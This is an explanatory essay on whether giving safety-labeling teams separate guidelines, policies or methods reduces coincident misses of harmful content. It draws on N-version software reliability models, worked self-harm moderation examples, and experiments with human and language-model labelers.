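| Arrangement | Both miss, original example | Both miss, with the unlisted harm |
|---|---|---|
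| One shared draft | 3.86% | 5.86% |
| Two separate drafts | 2.90% | 4.90% |
| Separate drafts and a different method for team B | 2.18% | 4.18% |

The unlisted harm adds almost exactly two percentage points to every row. Separate drafts still remove 0.96 points, but that is now a sixth of the total.

### When separating the teams is sure to help

Salako and Strigini proved three "preference criteria", each of which identifies a change that can't increase the average rate of coincident failure. The criteria apply to systems like the one in the example, where a single correct version is enough.

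#### Giving similar teams separate drafts

Under the simplest criterion, the developer can decouple two teams if their development processes are statistically identical. Decoupling means replacing an influence the teams share with two separate draws of the same kind, such as two policy drafts by separate writers of equal skill. Both teams respond to any given wording in the same way on average, so the covariance in the wording term is a variance. A variance can't be negative, so removing it can't make coincident failures more common.

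The proof assumes that the common influences are independent of one another and that decoupling changes nothing else; most importantly, it must not raise either team's own error rate. If inexperienced writers produced the separate drafts and got the fiction clause wrong 75% of the time instead of 50%, each team would miss 70% of the requests that depend on it. Both teams would miss 49%, which is more than the 41% they both miss when they share one draft with the usual 50% error rate. Separate drafts stop helping once each has about a 68% chance of getting the clause wrong.

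Removing a shared document without replacing it doesn't count as decoupling. Salako and Strigini make the same point about testing. Two programs that share a set of test cases would fail together less often, on average, if each had its own equivalent set, but skipping the tests could make both programs worse.

#### Giving different teams separate drafts

If the teams differ, separate drafts are sure to help only if a wording that makes an item harder for one team never tends to make it easier for the other. This means the covariance must be zero or positive for every item and every value of the other common influences. The condition is plausible in Salako and Strigini's example of a client who changes a deadline, because more time should make every input easier for both teams.

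An error in a policy will usually mislead both teams in the same direction, but there could be exceptions. Suppose one team consists of lawyers and the other of nurses, and the drafter might write a clause in either legal or clinical language. Each style helps one team and confuses the other, so if the teams share a draft, at least one is likely to understand the clause. If they use separate drafts, both might get the style that confuses them. When the covariance between the teams' error probabilities is negative throughout, the developer should keep the shared policy.

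#### Using two methods

Suppose a developer can choose between two labeling methods and expects the same rate of coincident misses whether both teams use the first or both use the second. The expected rate is then no higher if each team uses a different method. In the worked example, both teams would miss the same harmful item 2.90% of the time if both were weak on split requests, or if both were weak on slang. That rate would fall to 2.18% if one team were weak on split requests and the other on slang.

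The condition concerns pairs of teams, and equal error rates for the two methods are not enough to meet it. Suppose two kinds of item are equally common. Method A misses 5% of one kind and 15% of the other, and method B misses 0% and 20%, so each misses 10% overall.

| Methods | Calculation | Both teams miss |
|---|---|---|
| A and A | (0.05² + 0.15²) / 2 | 1.25% |
| A and B | (0.05 × 0 + 0.15 × 0.20) / 2 | 1.50% |
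| B and B | (0² + 0.20²) / 2 | 2.00% |

Here, using two methods is worse than using method A twice, because the same items are hard for both methods but method B's errors are more concentrated on them. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, call the result for identical methods the worst that can occur. That is too strong without the condition on pairs, because a mixed pair can do worse than the better of the two matched pairs, though not worse than the poorer one.

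The criterion doesn't extend to majority voting either. Suppose there are three rare kinds of harmful item, each 1% of the total, and three methods that each miss a different two of the three kinds. If all the teams use the same method, the system misses 2% of harmful items. If each team uses a different method, two of the three teams miss any given rare item, so a majority vote misses 3%. If a single flag is enough to block an item, the same three teams miss nothing. Littlewood and colleagues note that such cases exist, and Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule, free of unverifiable conditions, for the best arrangement under majority voting.

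### Why a shared clarification can still help

A developer who wants independent labels might refuse to send both teams the same clarification. Boeing rejected separately written software for its 777 airliner partly because isolating the teams would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, an important defense against errors in requirements. Salako and Strigini reply that a developer can use separate teams without isolating them completely. A correction sent to both teams removes a likely cause of error from both programs, though it may also give the teams the same view of the problem. Teams that communicate somewhat might therefore do better on average than isolated teams or a single version.

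In the worked example, suppose the developer asks a clinician how to treat dose requests presented as fiction and sends the answer to both teams. The answer is wrong 20% of the time, and both teams rely on it instead of their own drafts. The table compares this arrangement with one where each team uses its own draft, for requests whose labels depend on the clause.

| | Two separate drafts | One shared clarification |
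|---|---|---|
| Chance that the wording is wrong | 50% for each draft | 20% |
| Each team misses | 50% | 26% |
| Both teams miss | 25% | 17% |
| Chance that team B misses a request if team A does | 50% | 65% |

The clarification makes the teams more dependent, since a miss by team A now better predicts a miss by team B. But both teams err so much less often that coincident misses fall from 2.90% to 2.42% of all harmful items. In this example, the shared clarification is the better choice as long as it is wrong less than 30% of the time. Two clinicians who separately gave equally good answers, one to each team, would reduce coincident misses further, to 1.80%.

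Shared testing involves a similar trade-off. Popov and Littlewood studied programs that testers debug, and assumed that the testers recognize every failure and correct it perfectly. Under that assumption, testing can't make any input more difficult, but the inputs that remain difficult may be the same for both programs. In labeling, the same assumption would require an answer key with no errors.

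Salako and Strigini give no general criterion for deciding whether teams should exchange questions and advice. To decide, the developer would have to estimate whether the errors these exchanges remove outweigh the ones they spread.

### What the model cannot measure or decide

The model is much better for comparing plans than for predicting error rates. To estimate the difficulty of one item, a developer would need many teams to label it under the same conditions. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee had little data for estimating difficulty, and nearly twenty years later Popov and Littlewood still called the model "essentially a conceptual one". The preference criteria have the same limitation, since they show which of two plans is better but not by how much.

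AI makes repeated attempts easier to collect. Ron and colleagues obtained 48 working programs for the launch interceptor problem, enough to estimate roughly how difficult each input is. A developer could likewise have many language models label the same items, but the results would measure how hard the items are for those models, and human labelers might struggle with different items. To measure the wording term, the developer would also need many drafts of the policy.

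Counting coincident errors is easier, but the count alone isn't enough to identify their cause. In the worked example, a developer who knew that each team missed 6.8% on average and both missed 3.86% could calculate that coincident misses exceeded the rate expected under independence by 3.39 percentage points. The developer couldn't tell from those two figures that less than one point of the excess came from the shared draft.

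The same problem affects tests of AI-written code. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) compared programs that twelve language models wrote for 224 contest-style problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of cases in which every test passed from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain they would have expected if failures were independent. When the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the expected gain.

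In their calculation of independence, Nogueira and colleagues treat all tests as equally likely to cause a failure, so some of the shared failures may only reflect hard tests. They acknowledge that tests vary in difficulty, and they analyze ordinary and edge-case tests separately to reduce the problem. They describe the problem statements as precise and unambiguous, so unclear wording is probably not the main cause of the shared failures.

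The model also assumes a fixed mix of items, but users may change what they submit when they discover what gets through. Suppose people learn that presenting a request as fiction often works, and such requests grow from 6% to 30% of harmful items, replacing plain ones. Both teams would then miss 13.7% of harmful items with a shared draft and 8.9% with separate drafts. The benefit of the second draft would be five times as large as before, but the safeguard would be much weaker under either arrangement.

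For harmless items, by contrast, less overlap between the teams' errors means more errors overall, because the system blocks an item if either team flags it. If each team wrongly flags 5% of harmless items and both flag the same 3%, the system blocks 7%. If separate drafts reduce the overlap to 1%, it blocks 9%.

Finally, the model requires a definition of "wrong". Littlewood and colleagues point out that deciding whether a program has failed typically takes a specification complete enough to settle every case. Suppose a developer used the policy draft as that specification. If a wrong draft allows dose requests presented as fiction, the 90% of teams that follow it count as right and the other 10% count as wrong. The error rate is also 10% under a right draft, so it no longer depends on the wording. The wording term becomes zero, and the policy error disappears from the calculation. The developer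 needs a standard outside the policy to keep that error in the calculation.

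## What independent guidelines can and cannot make different

A developer who wants two labeling teams to make different mistakes has to decide how early to separate them. The teams might receive the same rulings in different words, or they might share nothing except the aim of preventing self-harm. Separating them earlier can affect more kinds of error, but the teams will always have something in common.

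### Four degrees of independence

The smallest change is to reword one team's guidelines. An editor might give one team a list of disallowed requests and the other a flowchart that leads to the same verdicts. If the policy wrongly counts any request that mentions a novel as help with fiction, both documents will contain that mistake, and both will lack any category the policy omits. But a phrase that misleads readers of the list may be clearer in the flowchart, and a different presentation can change which items people find hard.

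Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, a report for the British nuclear industry, use a game to show that the same problem can be harder in a different form. Two players take turns choosing from the numbers 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. The game is equivalent to tic-tac-toe, because the numbers can fill a three-by-three grid in which every winning line adds up to 15, but people find it much harder to play. Similarly, a flowchart whose first question is what all the user's messages request when read together might help labelers catch a dose request split over several messages, while a list of forbidden requests might not.

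A developer can also have each team draft its own guideline from one content policy. Suppose the policy says only that "help with fiction" is allowed. One team might allow any request that mentions a novel, while the other allows only details the story needs. Separate drafting can keep a mistaken ruling or a gap in the worked examples from affecting both teams, and it gives two people a chance to interpret an ambiguous clause correctly. But if the policy plainly allows doses in fiction, or leaves out emotional reliance on a chatbot, both guidelines will do the same if they follow it faithfully.

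If each team writes its own policy and taxonomy for the same harm, their omissions and wrong rules can also differ. One team might list emotional reliance while the other omits it. But the teams still share a general idea of self-harm, and if neither considers extreme fasting dangerous, both taxonomies will omit it. Items that are hard to judge will mostly remain hard under either policy.

Finally, the teams can ask different questions about each item. One might ask whether it breaks a rule, another whether an answer would help someone cause injury, and a third what the user intends. A labeler who asks about injury would not use the fiction ruling, so she would probably flag the novelist's request. But she might pass a message that praises suicide without giving practical information, while a labeler applying a rule against encouraging suicide would flag it.

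The table shows which errors each arrangement can make less likely to coincide.

| Arrangement | Omitted harm | Clear but wrong rule | Ambiguous clause | Hard application | What the teams still share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One guideline, reworded | No | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Every ruling, and the policy behind it |
| Separate guidelines, one policy | Only gaps in the guideline | Only rulings made in the guideline | Yes | A little | The policy and taxonomy |
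| Separate policies and taxonomies | Yes, if some drafters would think of the harm | Yes, if some drafters would reject the rule | Yes | A little | The idea of the harm, and often the employer |
| Different questions | Often | Often | Yes | Yes, if the questions call for different evidence | The overall aim, and the limits of what anyone knows |

Littlewood and Strigini grade software specifications in a similar way. Two specifications can express the same requirements differently, demand different properties that lead to the same behavior, or demand different behavior. They expect demanding different behavior to be the most effective, though it takes the most design work. Differences introduced early tend to carry over into later stages, since programmers who start from different designs face different coding tasks. But the same difficulties can reappear later, so Littlewood and Strigini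 advise checking for them.

### Separate drafts and required differences

Two teams that write their own policies may still work in much the same way. If two policy writers with similar training each draft a self-harm policy, the documents will differ only by chance. Separating the writers without requiring them to work differently is called decoupling. *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* (Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2014) calls the result of merely keeping developers apart "unforced" diversity. Forced diversity requires the writers to work differently, so one might derive rules from clinical cases and the other from the company's legal duties.

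The distinction is older than electronic computers. In an 1834 article on Babbage's calculating engine, quoted by Avizienis (1990) in *Software Fault Tolerance*, Dionysius Lardner recommended that separate people do the same calculation. He considered this check "still more decisive if they make their computations by different methods".

In the probability model, drafting guidelines separately can lower the average rate of coincident errors toward the level independence predicts, but never below it. The rate can fall below that level when teams use different methods.

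Suppose harmful items come in two equally common kinds: dose requests presented as fiction, and messages that encourage suicide without practical information. Teams that apply rules miss 50% of the first kind and 10% of the second. Teams that ask whether an answer would help someone cause injury miss 10% of the first kind and 50% of the second. Every team misses 30% of harmful items overall, so if their errors were independent, two teams would both miss 9%.

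| Teams | Calculation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Two apply separately drafted rules | (0.5² + 0.1²) / 2 | 13% |
| Two ask about injury, with separate instructions | (0.1² + 0.5²) / 2 | 13% |
| One applies rules, one asks about injury | (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5) / 2 | 5% |

Having each team write its own guidelines removes coincident errors caused by quirks in a shared draft. It doesn't give the teams different blind spots unless their instructions also make them examine the item differently.

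Hiring different kinds of people may not give a developer different blind spots. Littlewood and Strigini cite a software experiment by Westerman and colleagues that found no benefit from choosing people for their personal characteristics, although using different techniques did help. Choosing different people may help more in labeling, because labeling depends more on values. DICES annotators of different ages and levels of education disagreed about the same chatbot responses. But a guideline that requires labelers to set aside their personal beliefs, as AILuminate's does, is meant to suppress those differences.

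Requiring a different method doesn't guarantee that people will use it. In one experiment that Littlewood and Strigini describe, programmers had to write a control program in Prolog, a language based on logical rules. They imitated a conventional language instead, which probably made the program less reliable without making it usefully different. Labelers given a question about injury might likewise rely on a familiar list of banned topics.

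Someone also has to choose which differences to require. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a manager who prescribes algorithms adds detail to the document both teams share, which may lead them to similar mistakes. If one policy lead writes the questions for every team, that person's idea of harm will influence all the answers.

### When the drafters think alike

Drafting guidelines separately helps only if the drafters could have written something different. People who separately write self-harm policies for the same company have probably read the same public taxonomies and attended the same meetings, and they answer to the same managers. Using language models as drafters doesn't easily solve this problem. Ron and colleagues list shared training data and related models among the factors that could have made their coding agents less independent.

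This objection is serious for mistakes that nearly everyone makes, because two separate versions will usually both contain them. Littlewood and Strigini recommend forced diversity for anyone who expects such mistakes, but add that nobody knows how common they are. When drafters are more evenly divided, as in the fiction clause example, separate drafts still prevent many coincident errors.

Two versions of a program can be far from independent and still be much more reliable than one. Popov and colleagues paired each of the nine Virginia programs in the launch interceptor experiment with each of the 18 from Irvine, making 162 pairs. On average, a single program failed on 702 inputs in a million, and both programs in a pair failed on about 11. That joint failure rate was 30 times what it would be if the programs failed independently, but 64 times lower than the rate for a single program.

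The pairs varied greatly:

| Pairs of programs | Number |
|---|---|
| At least one program never failed | 72 |
| Both failed, but never on the same input | 54 |
| Both failed together more often than chance predicts | 36 |

Popov and colleagues argue that the pair should be judged by how often it fails, and that its distance from independence is irrelevant. They also caution that no theory justifies expecting the same ratios in another project. All these programs came from one specification, and the tests counted only departures from the gold program. The figures are therefore encouraging about application errors, but they can't show how much separate policies would reduce policy errors, which depends on how many drafters would have avoided each error.

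### Programs written from several specifications

A few software projects have used more than one specification. In 1983, Kelly and Avizienis reported an experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, that produced 18 versions of an airport scheduling program. The programmers worked from three specifications, one in the formal language OBJ, one in a semi-formal design language and one in English.

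The same person wrote all three specifications, however, so in Knight and Leveson's words "independence was syntactic only". A mistaken idea about how the scheduler should work could have entered every version, just as a mistake in a guideline can survive rewording. Knight and Leveson, who report that Kelly and Avizienis found 21 related faults, give no breakdown of the causes and point out that the experiment was not designed to test independence. The result shows that using three notations did not eliminate related faults, but not whether there would have been more with one notation.

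The form of a specification can still influence the programs. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Effect of Formal Specifications on Program Diversity*, McVittie, Yamamoto and Kelly (1992) examined nine versions of a communication protocol. Littlewood and Strigini report that programs written from one of the specifications tended to share details that the other programs lacked, although the investigators couldn't identify a direct cause. But programs with different details can fail on the same inputs, so this is only indirect evidence that different specifications reduce coincident failures.

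PODS, the European reactor project, separated the work further by using two specifications for three programs that all had to meet the same requirement. At least two teams must therefore have worked from the same specification. One of the project's aims was to evaluate a specification language called X-SPEX (Bishop, Esp and colleagues, *PODS*, 1986).

This is close to having two guidelines under one policy, and the results fit that comparison because the teams inherited the same gaps in the requirements but mostly filled them differently. It is unclear how much of the difference came from the second specification, because the teams also worked in different countries and the project used two programming languages.

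Ramamoorthy and colleagues came closer to using separate policies. They used two independent specifications in a formal language and checked them against each other mathematically before moving on to the programs. This check could find conflicts between the specifications, but not a mistake that both contained. Like some other early experiments, theirs also accepted any output on which two programs agreed, so it provides no evidence about how often independently written specifications share faults.

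None of these projects compared programs written from a shared specification with otherwise similar programs written from separate ones. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post about the coding-agent experiment, notes that people often suspect that the shared specification contributes to mistakes the programs have in common. Its author knows of no published study on the question.

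Bishop doubted that diverse specifications were worth using routinely. He thought they could reduce shared specification faults, but he was unsure of their effect on common design faults and saw a risk that the specifications would not be equivalent. Relatively formal notations had already proved effective against omissions and ambiguities. He expected projects to use one good specification method unless someone could show that the different specifications were mathematically equivalent.

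His first doubt applies fully to labeling, where there is even less evidence. The concern about equivalence applies differently, because two content policies that gave the same verdict on every item would also contain the same policy errors. A developer who wants protection from those errors therefore has to accept some disagreement. Littlewood and Strigini consider equivalence a smaller problem for simple protection systems in which either program can shut down a reactor, although a looser match may cause more needless shutdowns. These correspond to a classifier's false positives.

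### Functional diversity: measuring different things

Nuclear engineers can also protect a reactor against errors in the specification by having its safety channels measure different things. One channel might monitor temperature and another pressure, each with its own algorithm, preferably based on a different physical law. Either channel can shut the reactor down. This is called functional diversity. If the specification sets the temperature limit too high, two programs that process the same temperature readings to that specification will both have the wrong limit, but the pressure channel does not use that limit.

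In labeling, the counterpart is to have teams ask different questions about the same item. The fiction ruling matters to a team that checks whether a request breaks a rule. A team that asks whether an answer would help someone cause injury needs medical knowledge instead, and a team that asks about intent needs the rest of the conversation. The Stanford project commissioned by MLCommons came close to asking about intent when it considered how strongly a user's prompt indicated suicidal thoughts.

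To keep the benefit, the developer has to be careful how it improves each team. Littlewood and Strigini recommend correcting a method's weaknesses unless doing so would also remove its strengths. A slang glossary would probably help the injury team without making it more like the others. Giving that team the fiction ruling might make its labels more consistent, but the team would start to miss the requests it was there to catch.

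Littlewood and Strigini reject the general claim, often made by engineers, that functionally diverse channels fail independently. Channels that measure different variables still monitor the same reactor, and some emergencies may be difficult for all of them. If engineers can't predict how the reactor will behave in a rare situation, they may specify every channel incorrectly. Similarly, if nobody knows that a certain plant extract is poisonous, labelers will probably allow a query about preparing it, whichever of the three questions they ask.

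Similarities can also return at a later stage. Two channels may both need to filter electrical noise out of their readings, and their programmers may make the same mistake in the filter. The channels may also use the same software library or processor. Likewise, every labeling team has to understand a message before answering questions about it, so they could all misread unfamiliar slang.

### Choosing methods without knowing which is better

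A developer may hesitate to require two methods because one of them could be poor. Popov and colleagues show that using both is often safer, even if the methods make the same errors.

Suppose a classifier is inadequate if it misses more than 5% of harmful items. Labeling by method A leads to an inadequate classifier with probability qA, and method B does so with the higher probability qB. When either classifier can block an item, the pair can't miss more than its better member does, so it can be inadequate only if both members are. If the two developments are independent, a pair with one classifier of each kind is therefore inadequate with a probability of at most

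qA × qB.

If the developer lets each team choose, and a team chooses the better method with probability α, the upper limit is

(α × qA + (1 − α) × qB)².

For example, let qA be 10% and qB be 40%.

| How the teams get their methods | Greatest chance that the pair is inadequate |
|---|---|
| Both use method A | 0.10² = 1% |
| One uses each method | 0.10 × 0.40 = 4% |
| Each chooses at random | 0.25² = 6.25% |
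| Both use method B | 0.40² = 16% |

Letting the teams choose gives a lower limit than requiring both methods only if

α > 1 / (1 + √(qA / qB)).

In this example, the teams would have to choose the better method more than two-thirds of the time. If method B were ten times as likely as method A to produce an inadequate classifier, they would have to choose correctly at least 76% of the time. Requiring both methods is somewhat worse than letting the teams choose if they usually choose well, but much better if they usually choose badly.

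Popov and colleagues illustrate the result with programs that solve a mathematical problem called Factovisors. They compare pairs of any two programs with pairs of one C program and one Pascal program.

| | Any two programs | One C, one Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Both programs faulty | 3.87% | 2.15% |
| Both fail on the same input at least once | 2.32% | 1.62% |
| Share of pairs with two faulty programs that never fail together | about 40% | about 24% |

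(The first column includes each program paired with itself. Without those pairs, the 2.32% falls to about 2.18%.)

Requiring two languages helped overall because each mixed pair was certain to include a Pascal program, and only about 10% of the Pascal programs were faulty, compared with 21% of the C programs. Pairs chosen without regard to language usually contained no Pascal program, since 88% of the programs were in C. The requirement did not make the failures more different, and when both programs were faulty, the mixed pairs were more likely to fail together.

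The decision is harder if the developer has good evidence that one method is better. Using that method twice gives the lowest upper limit, but a mixed pair may still do better in practice if the two methods miss different items. Popov and colleagues have no theory that predicts how large this advantage will be.

Their calculation also assumes that the two developments are independent once their shared requirements are fixed, which doesn't mean that the requirements are correct. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a shared content policy contains an error serious enough to make both classifiers inadequate, and that otherwise the figures in the example apply. The upper limit for a pair that uses both methods then rises from 4% to

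0.20 + 0.80 × 0.04 = 23.2%.

Even if both teams applied the policy perfectly, 20% would remain. To reduce that part of the risk, the developer would have to improve the policy, give the teams separate policies, or have one team ask a question that doesn't depend on the policy.

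## Experiments that change the guideline and keep the items

So far, the case for separate guidelines rests on software experiments and on calculations with invented figures. Researchers could test it directly by having several teams label the same items, with some pairs of teams sharing a guideline and others not, and counting how often both teams in a pair are wrong on the same item. Several studies have changed the guideline and kept the items, but most measured how much the labels changed, which doesn't show whether errors coincided less often.

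### How to isolate the guideline's share

The test needs two separately drafted guidelines and at least two teams working from each, with labelers assigned at random. It also needs reference labels from people who have seen neither guideline, such as clinicians who know only what harm the developer wants to prevent. Otherwise, labels that repeat a guideline's errors could be scored as correct.

For each pair of teams, the experimenters count the harmful items that both missed and compare the count with what independence predicts:

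observed-to-expected ratio = items both teams miss / (number of items × team A's miss rate × team B's miss rate).

A ratio of 1 means that the errors coincide only as often as they would by chance. The comparable ratio for the 27 programs in the Knight and Leveson experiment was about 10.

Suppose the test set contains 1,000 harmful items. Each team misses 2% of the 800 plain ones and 60% of another 100 that are hard under any guideline. Of the last 100, 50 depend on one clause of the guideline and 50 on a second clause. One guideline has a mistake in the first clause, and the other has a mistake in the second. Each team misses 90% of the items that depend on a mistaken clause and 10% of those that depend on a correct one.

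| | Teams share a guideline | Teams use different guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Items each team misses | 126 | 126 |
| Both miss, if errors were independent | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Both miss, observed | 77.3 | 45.3 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 4.9 | 2.9 |

Sharing a guideline accounts for the difference of 32 items. When the guidelines differ, there are still 29 more joint misses than expected by chance, nearly all on the hard items. This excess would also include misses caused by any mistake found in both guidelines.

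The shared condition has to include pairs from both guidelines, or a difference in quality between the two could distort the result. Suppose two isolated and otherwise identical teams each miss an item with probability *e*₁ under one guideline and *e*₂ under the other. On average, sharing a guideline then raises the chance that both miss the item by

(*e*₁ − *e*₂)² / 2.

Averaged over many pairs of drafts, this increase equals the wording term in the probability model.

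An experiment with only one pair of drafts could easily mislead. In the earlier worked example, half of all drafts got the fiction clause wrong, so two drafts have an even chance of treating it the same way. The experiment would show no benefit from separate drafting if they did, and a benefit of 1.92 percentage points, twice the true average, if they didn't.

The test set would also have to be large. An experiment with one pair of teams in each condition would need roughly 3,000 harmful items to detect the average benefit in that example, 0.96 points. At the rate of 27 in 1,000 that Singh and colleagues found on Bluesky, a random sample would need more than 100,000 posts to include that many.

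Experimenters should report the counts along with the ratio. If each team misses half the items, the ratio can't exceed 2, however closely their errors match. A vague guideline that made both teams less accurate could therefore lower the ratio while increasing the number of harmful items that both teams missed.

### People given different instructions

In an early experiment, *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 56 people to one of two surveys about the same 20 German tweets on refugees. One survey showed Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other gave no definition and left people to rely on their own opinion.

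The 25 people who saw the definition called 32.6% of the tweets hate speech, compared with 40.3% for the 31 who didn't see it, a difference that could easily be chance. The definition did seem to make people more willing to ban tweets, since those who saw it wanted to ban 32.6% of them, compared with 17.6% for the others. People who saw the definition also answered the hate speech and ban questions differently in only 18 of 500 cases, which suggests that they had adopted Twitter's rule as their own view.

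Agreement within each group was very low. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance, ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the questions. Yet the two groups largely agreed with each other about which tweets were worse. Ross and colleagues calculated the share of each group that called each tweet hate speech, and the two groups' shares had a correlation of 0.895.

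If errors behave the same way, most of the difficult tweets would stay difficult under a different definition. That is only a guess, because the study had no reference labels to identify errors with. It also did not compare two groups that shared a definition. Averages over 25 or 31 people are noisy, so even those groups might not have correlated much more closely than 0.895.

Ross and colleagues concluded that labelers need more detailed instructions, and platforms now have very detailed ones. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted about 3,000 words in Bluesky's moderation policy and 26,000 in Meta's.

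Labels can change even when the definitions stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) gave 917 labelers identical definitions of hate speech and offensive language but used five different task layouts. Some labelers answered both questions on one screen, while others answered them on separate screens or finished one question for a whole batch of tweets before starting the other. The researchers collected three labels for each of 3,000 tweets under each layout. The share labeled hate speech ranged from 26.8% to 33.5% across layouts.

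Kern and colleagues then trained a separate set of classifiers on the labels from each layout, all starting from the same language model, BERT. For hate speech, the classifiers agreed with one another much more than the labels did:

| Compared across layouts | Krippendorff's alpha for hate speech |
|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.48–0.60 |
| Classifiers' predictions | 0.75–0.84 |

Training probably averaged out much of the labelers' individual noise. If so, a developer who compared only the two teams' labels would overestimate how different the resulting safeguards were. Each classifier also predicted labels from its own layout no better than labels from the other layouts, so the classifiers don't seem to have learned distinct standards from the layouts.

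This experiment has the same two gaps as the one by Ross and colleagues. Kern and colleagues declined to treat any labels as the truth, because the truth is hard to define for hate speech. They also did not collect a second set of labels under the same layout for comparison.

Worked examples can have a large effect, at least when people write items instead of labeling them. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined 14 datasets of questions written by crowdworkers to test language models. On average, 73% of the example questions in the instructions followed a single pattern, such as "How long did...", and about 60% of the questions the crowdworkers wrote followed the same patterns.

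To find out whether the examples were responsible, the researchers asked ten people to write questions for two of the tasks, with and without seeing examples.

| | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Event duration: questions using "how long" | 68% | 38% |
| Event duration: distinct patterns | 4 | 10 |
| References in a text: questions using "what is the name" | 32% | 8% |
| References in a text: distinct patterns | 5 | 9 |

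This test is small, but it isolates the effect of the examples better than the survey of datasets does. The same thing could happen to safety teams that write test prompts. If every worked example of a disguised self-harm request mentions a novel, two teams given those examples will probably both write many prompts about novels and few about screenplays or games.

Parmar and colleagues also trained some models only on questions that followed the dominant pattern. On a scale of 0 to 100, the smaller models averaged 55.9 on test questions that followed the pattern and 42.2 on the rest. When trained on all the questions, they averaged 56.4 and 52.4. The errors were therefore concentrated on the kinds of questions the examples had left out, and two models trained this way would presumably share many of them. Nobody tested this by training a second model on questions written from different examples.

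### Language models given different policies

Kern and colleagues noted that nobody yet knew whether language models were as sensitive to task design as people are. Researchers have since tested how models respond to policy wording. A model can label the same items under dozens of policies without getting tired or remembering its earlier answers, which makes the crossed design much cheaper.

In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) assembled definitions of hate speech from interchangeable parts, such as a list of protected characteristics or a sentence about irony and coded language. They gave the definitions to three small models, which have since been superseded, and scored the answers against the existing labels for 3,901 items from each of three datasets.

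No definition was best for every model. On HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech classifiers, Mistral 7B's macro-F1 score ranged from 73.9 to 81.7 depending on the definition. Llama 3 8B did best on HateCheck with no definition, scoring 84.8, possibly because it had seen the cases in training.

Melis and colleagues also broke the errors down by type, which is more relevant to a developer with two guidelines. With no definition, Mistral misjudged 35% of the harmless posts that were written to look hateful. A definition that listed exceptions reduced this to 23%, but the model then missed more of the disguised hate speech. Changing the definition thus moved errors from one kind of post to another, and two classifiers with different weaknesses could in principle catch each other's errors. But these are error rates for whole groups of posts, so they don't show whether two definitions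 failed on the same posts.

For some groups of posts, the error rates are high enough to guarantee that errors overlap. Llama 3 misjudged 93.75% of posts that quote hateful statements in order to condemn them. If its error rate were that high under each of two definitions, it would misjudge at least 87.5% of those posts under both.

#### Rewording a policy and changing its threshold

The best-controlled of these experiments is in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026). The researchers gave language models a safety policy and records of AI agents' actions, and asked whether each agent had behaved safely. They then reworded the policy without changing its meaning, by changing the sentence structure, substituting synonyms, or moving the exceptions to the front. Three people had to agree that each rewrite left the policy's scope, exceptions and strictness unchanged.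 In a separate test, the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, for example by prohibiting "clear and significant violations" instead of any violation.

They also ran the original policy three times to measure how often a model changed its verdict when the policy stayed the same. The experiments with human labelers lacked this baseline.

| Model | Verdicts that differ between identical runs | Additional changes after an equivalent rewrite | Changes from strict to lenient policy |
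|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Most of GPT-5.4-mini's changes were noise, but without the baseline it would have looked very sensitive to wording. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model, changed its verdicts no more often after a rewrite than when it was given the same text again. In Weng and colleagues' figures, the change in strictness altered more than four times as many verdicts as the average rewrite did in every model. This doesn't support their conclusion that models react about as strongly to meaningless rewrites as to meaningful changes.

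These numbers are discouraging for a developer who hopes that rewording a guideline will produce different errors. A substantive change affects the labels much more, but that doesn't make it more useful. When the lenient policy replaced the strict one, DeepSeek-V3.2 changed its verdict on 141 of 200 items (70.5%), every time from "unsafe" to "safe". The lenient version therefore missed every unsafe item that the strict version missed. A developer who flagged an item whenever either version did would have flagged the same items with the strict version alone.

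Rewriting the guideline changed some verdicts in both directions, including some on items whose correct label was clear. Each change on such an item either corrected an error or introduced one, and both count equally toward the rate of change. Weng and colleagues did not count the items that received a wrong verdict under both versions of the guideline.

Their results also suggest that sensitivity to wording depends on the model as much as on the text. For any two models, when at least one changed its verdict on an item, both did so less than a fifth of the time. When the researchers repeated the test with a second policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the model least affected by rewrites to the most affected. Results from one model and one pair of guidelines could therefore be very unrepresentative.

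#### Written rules or past decisions

Majumdar and colleagues compared two ways of conveying the same policy, using ModerationBench, their benchmark of 4,000 Bluesky posts. They gave some models up to 3,000 words of written policy, including the reasons for the rules and details of what each covers. In the other condition, the models received only short definitions of the labels, ten posts that Bluesky had moderated under each label, and ten safe posts.

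On 1,000 random posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, had an F1 score of 0.60 with written rules and 0.59 with examples. Scores this close could come from the same errors or from entirely different ones.

The difference was clearer for Gemma 4, an open model, on 1,000 posts that resembled moderated ones but Bluesky had left unlabeled. About 346 of them were harmful.

| Gemma 4 | Written policy | Examples |
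|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts caught | 88% | 98% |
| Flagged posts that were harmful | 75% | 70% |
| Harmful posts missed | about 42 | about 7 |

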